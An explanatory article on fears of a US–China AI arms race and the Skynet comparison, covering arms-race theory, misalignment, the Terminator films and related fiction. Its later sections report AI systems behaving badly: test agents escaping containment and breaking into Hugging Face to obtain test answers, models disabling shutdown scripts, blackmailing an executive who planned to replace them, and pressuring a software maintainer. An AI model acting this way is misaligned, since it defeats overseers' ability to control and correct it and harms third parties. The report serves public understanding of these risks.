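# Fears of a US–China AI arms race and the "Skynet" comparison

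## What do people fear in an AI arms race?

An AI arms race is a competition in which states build up artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for military advantage, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, home to the companies that make the world's most capable AI. Officials in Washington use the race to argue for speed, while critics warn about it, and many of them cite Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

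People fear different things about the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers: the rival could win, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of the AI itself. People also feared defeat and war during the Cold War nuclear contest, but the fear that a technology might act against everyone, including its builders, is new. The dangers differ in who does the harm and what would prevent it, and a precaution against one can make another worse.

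### What kind of race

Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. In a 1979 article, Michael D. Wallace reserved the term for states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending rises abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race, it passes 10 percent and can reach 25. Standard examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre applied Wallace's test to military AI and judged that it did not qualify as an arms race, since AI took up only about 0.7 percent of the US defence budget in 2020. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent. Everyday usage is looser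 and covers any build-up driven by fear of a rival, regardless of how much is spent.

AI is also harder to count than the battleships of earlier arms races. It is a general-purpose technology, which Scharre compares to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and the same system can serve a bank, a hospital or an army.

Much of what newspapers call the AI race is commercial competition between companies. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives this competition, that the leading firms are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. Several firms can prosper in the same market, but states in an arms race tend to count a rival's gain as their own loss, even when they are not at war.

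A sporting race differs again, because it ends. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares the contest with China to the space race, which clearly ended when Americans planted a flag on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such end point, because capabilities keep accumulating and knowledge leaks to rivals. The American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. They argue that a leader could make its victory permanent only by using a temporary advantage to cripple the loser.

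Those who do see a finish line tend to place it at a particular kind of machine.

### The machines and their makers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions differ. Rendall and colleagues require AI to match the most competent humans on most tasks, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, require human performance on "all or almost all" of them. These differences allow a few researchers to hold that AGI has already arrived while others still expect it within a decade. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have since moved to earlier dates.

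Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", with capitals, more broadly as its name for AI of every kind.) The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI that can do AI research could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. Researchers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion. The country where it happened might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals.

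People who think the race has a finish line and people who don't disagree mainly about whether self-improving AI would give the leader a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson grant that it is the strongest argument for a lasting lead, but they expect hardware and electricity bottlenecks to bring diminishing returns, and they think the runner-up would soon enter the same cycle of self-improvement. If they are right, the country in second place would be some months or years behind, but if they are wrong, it might lose everything, and the urgency in Washington makes more sense.

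In December 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision, alone or in large teams. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI writes most of the code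 at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Methods for keeping such systems in line with their makers' wishes have not advanced as quickly and remain imperfect.

Private companies, not government laboratories, build these models. The American leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind the most advanced American ones. The US government uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, while the Chinese government supports its industry through state plans and a policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Both countries' armed forces are also customers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the US military to build AI into a variety of its systems, and the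 Chinese military buys much of its AI from private firms.

### Being overtaken

One fear is of losing the race to the People's Republic of China (P.R.C.). US Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused AI development to work on safety, Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In this scenario, the AI does what its owners want, and the harm comes from a foreign government using it to gain better weapons, better spies and more economic leverage than anyone can resist.

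The obvious protection is to stay ahead, or at least level. An agreement that kept every state from gaining such a lead would also work, if each side could check that the other was complying. Chinese officials have grounds for the fear too. An official in Beijing who takes seriously the AI Action Plan's goal of dominance in a "global race" has the same reason for alarm that Vance has. Deciding to race does not ensure protection, because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, at most one party can win and nobody can guarantee which.

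### Stumbling into war

A war could come without either government wanting one. International relations scholars explain this through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other arms in turn. Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978. Scharre gives an example from the First World War, when fears about French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own. Both armies ended up with a weapon that added to their soldiers' suffering and gave neither side much advantage. A rival's insecurity can help a state by deterring attack, but the rival's response to it can be dangerous.

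The leaders of a nuclear power might decide to bomb a rival's data centres while they still could if they learned that the rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly and might soon be able to find their submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In this scenario, people cause the harm by acting on fear and bad information, even if the AI obeys its operators and is less capable than the other side believes. The protections are the same as in any crisis: reliable communication, some knowledge of what the rival's systems can do, and time to think.

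Automation leaves people less time to make decisions. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, once asked how America should respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made decisions faster than people could, even if those decisions were bad. The formal term for such machines is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross explains that the person who launches such a weapon does not choose the specific target and may not even know what it is.

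Lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US military defines them by the role left to the human operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that this definition depends on function rather than physical form, so a plain-looking drone can qualify while a remote-controlled humanoid robot does not. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive that contains this definition.

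Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. In August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross renewed their call for bans and restrictions on such weapons, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). These drones are nowhere near AGI, but they can kill the wrong people or help to widen a war while working exactly as designed.

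### Losing control

The remaining fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users want. This can happen without any malice, because developers train these systems by rewarding results and cannot fully predict what a system will learn from the rewards. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game, always leaving the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to go to that spot, but its trainers thought it had learned to collect the coin.

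Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues add that there must be "no clear path to regaining control", which is a much stricter condition. They also distinguish a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer supervise those decisions, even though no system resists them.

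A misaligned system may remain under human control if the safeguards around it are good enough. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates misalignment from loss of control. The paper reviews 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication, and rates the case "weakly plausible". This rating measures the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of loss of control, and it is based on models from mid-2025 or earlier. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The companies noticed and reported the escapes, which is far from a system that nobody can stop, but their containment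 had still failed.

Here the harm would come from the machine, and the nationality of its builders would not protect anyone. Better alignment and monitoring would help, as would a willingness to hold a system back until both are good enough. Rendall and colleagues argue that since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

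A government that fears losing the race may not want to take the time to test its AI systems. Hegseth has written of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would allow time for safety work. That holds only if the United States is prepared to slow down and let its lead shrink.

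### Where Skynet fits

In The Terminator, Skynet is a defence computer that escapes its makers' control and starts a nuclear war. The story combines two fears, losing control of AI and nuclear war, but either could happen without the other. Two governments with perfectly obedient AI could still frighten each other into a nuclear exchange. A superintelligence beyond human control could do its damage without missiles, and without hating anyone or being conscious. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, and harm them as a side effect of using up resources they need.

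These fears call for different policies. A rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons would prevent the disaster in *The Terminator*, but it would do little to stop an AI that used persuasion and stolen computing power. Even if misalignment were completely solved, the United States and China would still be nuclear powers watching each other's data centres.

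## What is Skynet, and who invokes it?

Skynet is the enemy in the *Terminator* films, a series that director James Cameron and producer Gale Anne Hurd began in 1984. It hardly ever appears on screen. In the first film, the audience learns about it from Kyle Reese, a soldier who travels back from 2029 to protect Sarah Connor, whose unborn son will lead the human resistance. Skynet has sent the Terminator, a robot in human skin, to kill her before he is born. Most of what people mean by "Skynet" comes from a short speech by Reese and a longer explanation in the 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*.

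### How the machine takes over

In Reese's account, the US military has entrusted its defences to a new computer network, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". The commands responsible for America's nuclear bombers and missiles and for its air defence use it. The network becomes intelligent and concludes that all people are a threat, including those on its own side. It chooses extermination "in a microsecond" and starts a nuclear war whose survivors do not know who fired first.

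In the sequel, a fictional contractor, Cyberdyne Systems, becomes the military's largest supplier of computers. Its hardware goes into stealth bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews. Congress votes to fund Skynet, and the system goes online on 4 August 1997. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes the line "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." Skynet learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing American missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterstrike to destroy its enemies in the United States, and three billion people die.

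In the Skynet story, the air force buys uncrewed bombers because they fly better than crewed ones, and the computer flying them does so well that it seems a good choice to run everything else. Nobody intends it to rule the world. These purchases make sense only because America has a nuclear-armed rival that could destroy it in half an hour. Without that threat, America would have little reason to take the decision to launch away from people.

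Skynet also uses the rivalry as a weapon. It attacks Russia, which has promised to retaliate, so it doesn't need to control any Russian missiles itself. In the film, Sarah's son John asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now America's friends. The question was topical in the summer of 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Hostility was fading, but Skynet needed only the missiles and the plans for using them, and both were still in place.

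The two films give the machine different motives. In the first, Reese says that Skynet decided to destroy humanity without provocation. In the sequel, it attacks to protect itself when people try to switch it off, which is the part many people remember as central to the story. Later films changed the machine as technology changed. In *Terminator 3* (2003), commanders activate Skynet to stop a computer virus that is crippling their networks, unaware that Skynet is the virus. It runs on thousands of computers around the world, so the heroes find no central machine to destroy. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) replaces Skynet with Legion, an AI designed for cyberwarfare.

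### Doomsday machines before Skynet

Cameron was working in an established genre. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life on the surface of the Earth if anyone attacks the country, and that nobody can switch off. The Soviet ambassador explains that his government could no longer afford the arms race, and that it made up its mind on learning from the *New York Times* that the Americans were working on something similar. The device has no intelligence at all. It is dangerous because it is automatic, and because the Soviet leaders had not yet told anyone about it when a rogue American general ordered an attack. (The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system for retaliation, which became known as the "dead hand".)

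In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the Americans, Russians and Chinese each build a giant computer to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Ellison later complained that *The Terminator* had borrowed from one of his television scripts, about soldiers from the future, and an acknowledgement to him was added to the film's credits.

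*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, comes closest to Skynet. The US president announces that a computer sealed inside a mountain now controls the country's nuclear missiles, and says this will help keep the peace because a machine cannot lose its temper. The computer soon detects a similar system that the Soviet Union has secretly built. The two machines ask for a connection, and when the governments cut it, each machine launches a missile. The governments restore the connection, but too late to save one of the targets. The machines, each built to protect one state from the other, then merge, take control of both states, and offer humanity peace in exchange for obedience.

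*WarGames* (1983) is the only one of these films with a well-documented effect on government. In its opening scenes, more than a fifth of America's missile crews do not turn their launch keys during a surprise drill, so officials replace the crews with a computer. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into it by accident and starts a game of "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer does not distinguish the game from reality and tries to launch the missiles. It stops only after playing every version of the war and finding that none has a winner.

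The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory*, his 2016 history of cyberwar. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, Reagan described the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984, a month before *The Terminator* opened, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in it.

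Reagan's question was about the boy rather than the machine, and the directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, not with letting a computer decide on nuclear war. The film also owed some of its influence to an expert. According to Kaplan, the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers. His warning reached the president through the film in 1983.

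### Real systems with the name

Several real systems are called Skynet, and the oldest predates the film by fifteen years. Britain launched Skynet 1A, its first military communications satellite, in November 1969, and its armed forces still use Skynet satellites to relay messages. Babcock International now operates them for the Ministry of Defence.

The NSA's SKYNET has more in common with the fears the name now evokes. In May 2015 *The Intercept* published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. The programme applied machine learning to mobile phone records from Pakistan to look for people whose calls and travel resembled those of al-Qaeda's couriers. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whose job included meeting militants. The slides do not show whether a high score ever led to a drone strike.

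China's police have been building a network of street cameras called Tianwang, literally "sky net" or "heaven's net", since the mid-2000s. State media said in 2017 that it had more than 20 million cameras. The name alludes to a line in the *Daodejing*, the Daoist classic, that heaven's net has a wide mesh yet lets nothing slip through. Since 2015 the Chinese authorities have also used the name for a campaign to bring back corruption suspects who have fled abroad. Chinese translators use the same two characters for the computer in the films, so "China's Skynet" is a fair translation, but it is a misleading description. The cameras are unarmed and extend the reach of the police over citizens, and critics usually object that the government's control is too strong.

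### Warnings

People who compare real AI to Skynet usually do so to warn about a technology, accuse a rival, make a joke or dismiss someone else's worry.

The best-known warning from inside the US military came from Air Force General Paul Selva, then its second-highest-ranking officer. At a public event in January 2016, the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon asked him about uncrewed trucks and submarines; the transcript is in the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). Selva answered that the military could already build autonomous vehicles of every kind, and that the harder problem was what he called the "terminator conundrum". If such a vehicle could kill and had an intelligence of its own, he asked, how would anyone know "with certainty what it's going to do"?

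O'Hanlon objected that weapons of this sort already existed, since a sea mine can explode by itself when it detects a certain sound. Selva called such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent". An engineer writes the mine's instructions and tests them, so its behaviour is known in advance. With AI, a commander might tell a weapon to learn for itself what a target looks like. Selva was willing to let the machine learn this and identify the target, but a person would have to decide whether to attack it. The conundrum is therefore closer to the case of the video-game agent and its coin, where the trainers misjudged what the machine had learned, than to a robot rebellion.

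Selva wanted a national and international debate before anyone built such a weapon. Garamone wrote in *Vice Chairman*, the military's own news report of the event, that the world would face the conundrum "sooner rather than later". That August, Selva said the United States would not build weapons that relieve people of the decision to use violence, calling this "a fairly bright line" (Garamone, 2016). He added that a fully robotic weapon was already possible, though "not terribly good", and that other countries or armed groups might ignore any international limits and build "something like a Terminator" with "no conscience".

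In the January speech, the film illustrated the danger of the technology itself, whoever built it. By August, the concern was mainly that someone else would build it, which also worried Robert Work. Selva drew the moderate conclusion that states should define limits so that they can recognise violations. Someone else could as easily conclude from the same concern that America should build such weapons first.

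James Cameron has been warning about AI since chatbots became popular. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he told CTV News in July 2023 (*I warned you guys in 1984*). He said that companies developing AI for profit were "teaching greed" and that those developing it for defence were "teaching paranoia". He saw its use in weapons as the biggest danger, because it would start something like a nuclear arms race, with each side reasoning that if it did not build the weapons, "the other guys are for sure going to build it". This is the security dilemma, and it matches the Skynet plot better than most uses of the comparison do.

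In August 2025, director James Cameron named superintelligence as one of three threats to humanity's existence. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes his fear of "a Terminator-style apocalypse" if states connect AI to weapons, including nuclear ones. Cameron argued that modern war leaves so little time for decisions that commanders might need a superintelligence to keep up, though he hoped they would keep a human involved.

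Cameron's claim to have warned everyone in 1984 deserves some scepticism. Kellman and Bahr doubt that he was sounding an alarm at the time, and mention the story that the idea for the film came from a fever dream. He also does not oppose AI in general, and in 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image-generating software. None of this refutes the argument about decision time, which depends on how fast weapons are and is no stronger because he made the films.

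Few of these warnings mention China by name. One exception is *The Code War* (Prodan, 2026), in which Emanuel Prodan, a US Air Force officer, treats science fiction as prophecy about the contest between the US and China. Prodan concedes that citing *Terminator* "may seem unacademic" but points out that science fiction predicted the submarine and the atomic bomb. It also predicted many things that never happened, which weakens the point. The article ends by describing an AI much like Skynet, "bent on eliminating the sole threat to its survival: humans". To avoid this, Prodan wants the two governments to agree on common rules, but grants that either would make itself vulnerable by pausing alone. Prodan uses the film to argue against an arms race, although the article also says that America must win if there is one.

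### An accusation from Beijing

China's government has cited The Terminator to criticise the United States. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked Chinese defence ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that unrestricted military use, and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", would weaken moral restraint in war and could make the technology uncontrollable. He said the dystopia in "the American film The Terminator could one day come true".

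The statement is authentic. China's Ministry of National Defense published it in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI should remain under human direction and not run out of control"), which appeared in Chinese and English on the ministry's official social media account. The English version differs slightly from the Chinese, adding that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text instead states the vaguer principle that people should direct the military use of AI.

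News agencies spread the remark widely. Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reported it alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The accusation was well timed, because an American company was raising a similar objection. Jiang also accused Washington of seeking "absolute military dominance" through technology, and contrasted this with China's preference for rules made through the United Nations.

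Like Selva in August 2016, Jiang describes a military that keeps people in charge and a foreign one that may not. Neither statement is evidence of what the speaker's own side will do under pressure. Jiang did not say how the Chinese military limits what its own AI systems may decide. Whether the general point about algorithms and killing is sound does not depend on which country's official makes it about the other.

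### Jokes about Lavender

The jokes tend to appear when a real system resembles the films in some unpleasant detail. Lavender, a program the Israeli military has used to help choose targets, searches intelligence databases. An intelligence officer who used it told the Associated Press that it scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli magazine *+972* brought it to wide attention in April 2024 with a report that officers had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military says its analysts independently check the system's suggestions with senior officers and weigh the harm to civilians as international law requires.

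Kellman and Bahr quote a reaction from Reddit, that Skynet had arrived and had "a pleasant name (Lavender)". The joke is also an accusation, since it contrasts the name of a flower with a kill list. The comparison to the fictional Skynet is less accurate, because Lavender does not launch anything or pursue aims of its own. The dispute is over how carefully people check its output before they kill someone. The NSA's SKYNET, whose name was presumably also a joke, would be a closer comparison because it too scored people on their data.

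### "Skynet Day"

The comparison reached its largest audience in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and passwords, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not know whose AI it was and reported the break-in to the police.

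Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

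Kellman and Bahr, writing for the Associated Press, reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, though they do not say who coined it. No machine escaped that day, which was the day after OpenAI's announcement and almost two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from late August, traces events back to May, when agents that were meant to work separately during training began leaving notes for one another and one of them reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this before the end of the month, but the people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not grasp what it meant. They repaired the damage and resumed testing, and the agents soon found new ways to communicate. The real event built up over about ten weeks, with no single moment like Skynet's 2:14 a.m.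 on 29 August.

Unlike Skynet, the agents were trying to score well on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their shared notes during the incident. Training had rewarded models for finding answers, sometimes by cheating, and had not taught them to give up on a task that might be impossible. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading system would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

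Some of what OpenAI found in the records is still disturbing. The agents divided up the work and called themselves a "swarm". One hesitated because its next step looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others read the shared notes and refused to take part, including one that called the work "clearly unethical".

OpenAI blames its own precautions as well as the models. Its later tests found that attempts to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Had its monitoring tools been running, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own findings, and it has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed. But it also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which suggests it was not playing the incident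 down. It deactivated and encrypted the research model, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI was able to shut its model down, whereas in the film the attempt to switch Skynet off starts the war.

Others in the industry also took the matter seriously. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in AI, told colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". Some observers drew the narrower lesson that companies need better AI for defence. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader called the events "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another corrected this to *Terminator 3*. The correction is right, since the third film is the one in which the AI spreads through other people's computers. *WarGames* might be a better match than either, although in that 1983 film a boy breaks into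 a computer, whereas in 2026 the AI was the intruder.

No government ordered the attack and no foreign rival was involved in it, but a Chinese model helped to reconstruct what the American models had done. Hugging Face first asked leading commercial models to analyse the intruder's activity, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run.

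### Dismissals

Invoking Skynet also makes it easy to dismiss a worry about AI, because almost nobody expects the plot of the films to come true. Kellman and Bahr partly do this in their own warning. They write that Skynet "looks more like a forecast" than it used to, but soon assure readers that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Both statements can be true, since the first is about AI that acts in ways its makers did not foresee and the second is about a self-aware computer with nuclear missiles.

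The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the scientific case for dismissing fears of Skynet in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved in competition with one another, and AI has no such history. This is a strong reply to Reese's speech in the first film, but it is less reassuring about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were looking for the answers to a test and showed no interest in ruling anyone.

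## Does the Skynet comparison inform or mislead?

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI tend to take seriously one part of the *Terminator* story, in which the machine resists being switched off. They reject most of the rest, and some of the strongest criticism of the comparison comes from people who think the danger is real.

### Feature by feature

In *Terminator 2*, the trouble starts when Skynet becomes self-aware, but the main arguments about loss of control do not assume that AI will become self-aware. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argued in 2014 that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A chess program beats a grandmaster without experiencing anything, and a more general system might outmanoeuvre its operators in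 the same way.

Some scholars still define the danger much as the film does. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". The review only covers papers up to September 2024 and leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the technical work on safety appears, so it is a better guide to views in academic journals than to those of people who test AI models.

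Those models do have a more mundane kind of self-knowledge. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that newer versions of Anthropic's Claude produced text stating that they were in a test more often than older ones did. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, safety testing would be unreliable, whether or not the model had an inner life.

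The danger could also build slowly, as it did before "Skynet Day." An intelligence explosion, if one happened, could be much faster.

Nothing in the evidence so far resembles Skynet's hatred of humanity. In a hacking test that the institute ran in July with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which reported on the test in October, says that no harm resulted. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Even without malice, the models acted inconsiderately. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked no less often, although it often called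 such an attack harmful when asked separately.

The robots are the least accurate part of the Skynet comparison. Skynet itself has no body, but newspapers illustrate articles about AI with pictures of its Terminator robots. The systems that worry researchers run in data centres and act through the internet. Skynet's military origin fits only loosely, since companies build today's models and armies are just some of their customers.

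The Skynet comparison is partly accurate about authority over weapons. No government has announced that an AI model may launch its nuclear missiles, but drones that attack without explicit human permission are already in use in Ukraine. Militaries are giving machines this authority gradually, starting with small weapons. The hacking incidents also raise the possibility that an AI agent could gain access nobody had given it, though breaking into a website for software developers is far easier than breaking into a nuclear command system.

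Resistance to shutdown is the closest match to Skynet. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit group, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that a script was about to shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the script and kept working. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the test and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions stated plainly that shutdown took priority. They concluded that the model had misjudged which instruction mattered more, which is different from acting to survive. Palisade then tried more explicit instructions on newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Several still interfered with the shutdown, in some set-ups as often as 97 percent of the time.

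Anthropic published a more dramatic experiment that year. It gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair, including Claude Opus 4 in 96 percent of runs and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so these figures do not predict how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. They do show that the behaviour is not limited to models from one company or country.

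### Harm without malice

A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without hating anyone or fearing death. Russell illustrated this in a 2019 online debate with Yann LeCun, whose article "Don't Fear the Terminator" had just appeared. His example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability *p* that someone nearby will switch it off first. If the robot leaves that person alone, its chance of success is at most 1 − *p*, but if it can disable the person, it is certain to succeed. A robot that always chooses the best plan will therefore disable the person whenever it can and *p* is above zero.

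LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such a bare objective without adding safeguards. That is a fair answer to the coffee robot example. The remaining question is whether engineers can write down, or train in, everything a machine must not do. Events in 2026 support Russell here, since OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted their models to respect limits and the models still worked around them. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are doing something wrong.

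In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) finds this line of thought too speculative. Grba sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. But the coffee robot disables the person only as a step towards getting the coffee, without any goal of domination. Grba's other objection, that Russell writes about aligning AI with human interests as if people agreed on what those are, is harder to answer. Two rival governments do not agree, and an AI that served one of them perfectly could be a disaster for the other.

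### Arguing from a film

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has done more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI could kill everyone, objected to the *Terminator* comparison in 2007. More than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning that film, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that a story cannot serve as a forecast, because a storyteller has to choose one future and fill in its details, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many. Storytellers also favor futures that are entertaining. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a victory over robot warriors, but not much fun to watch.

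Yudkowsky makes the point in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these to four, and only then would it make sense to ask whether *The Matrix* was the right one. Someone who opens the discussion with the film has skipped gathering nearly all of that evidence. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to Skynet. Its plot requires the military to give a machine control of the missiles, the machine to turn on people, and the attempt to switch it off to fail. If each step had an even chance given the ones before, the whole plot would have one chance in eight, and every added detail would lower it further.

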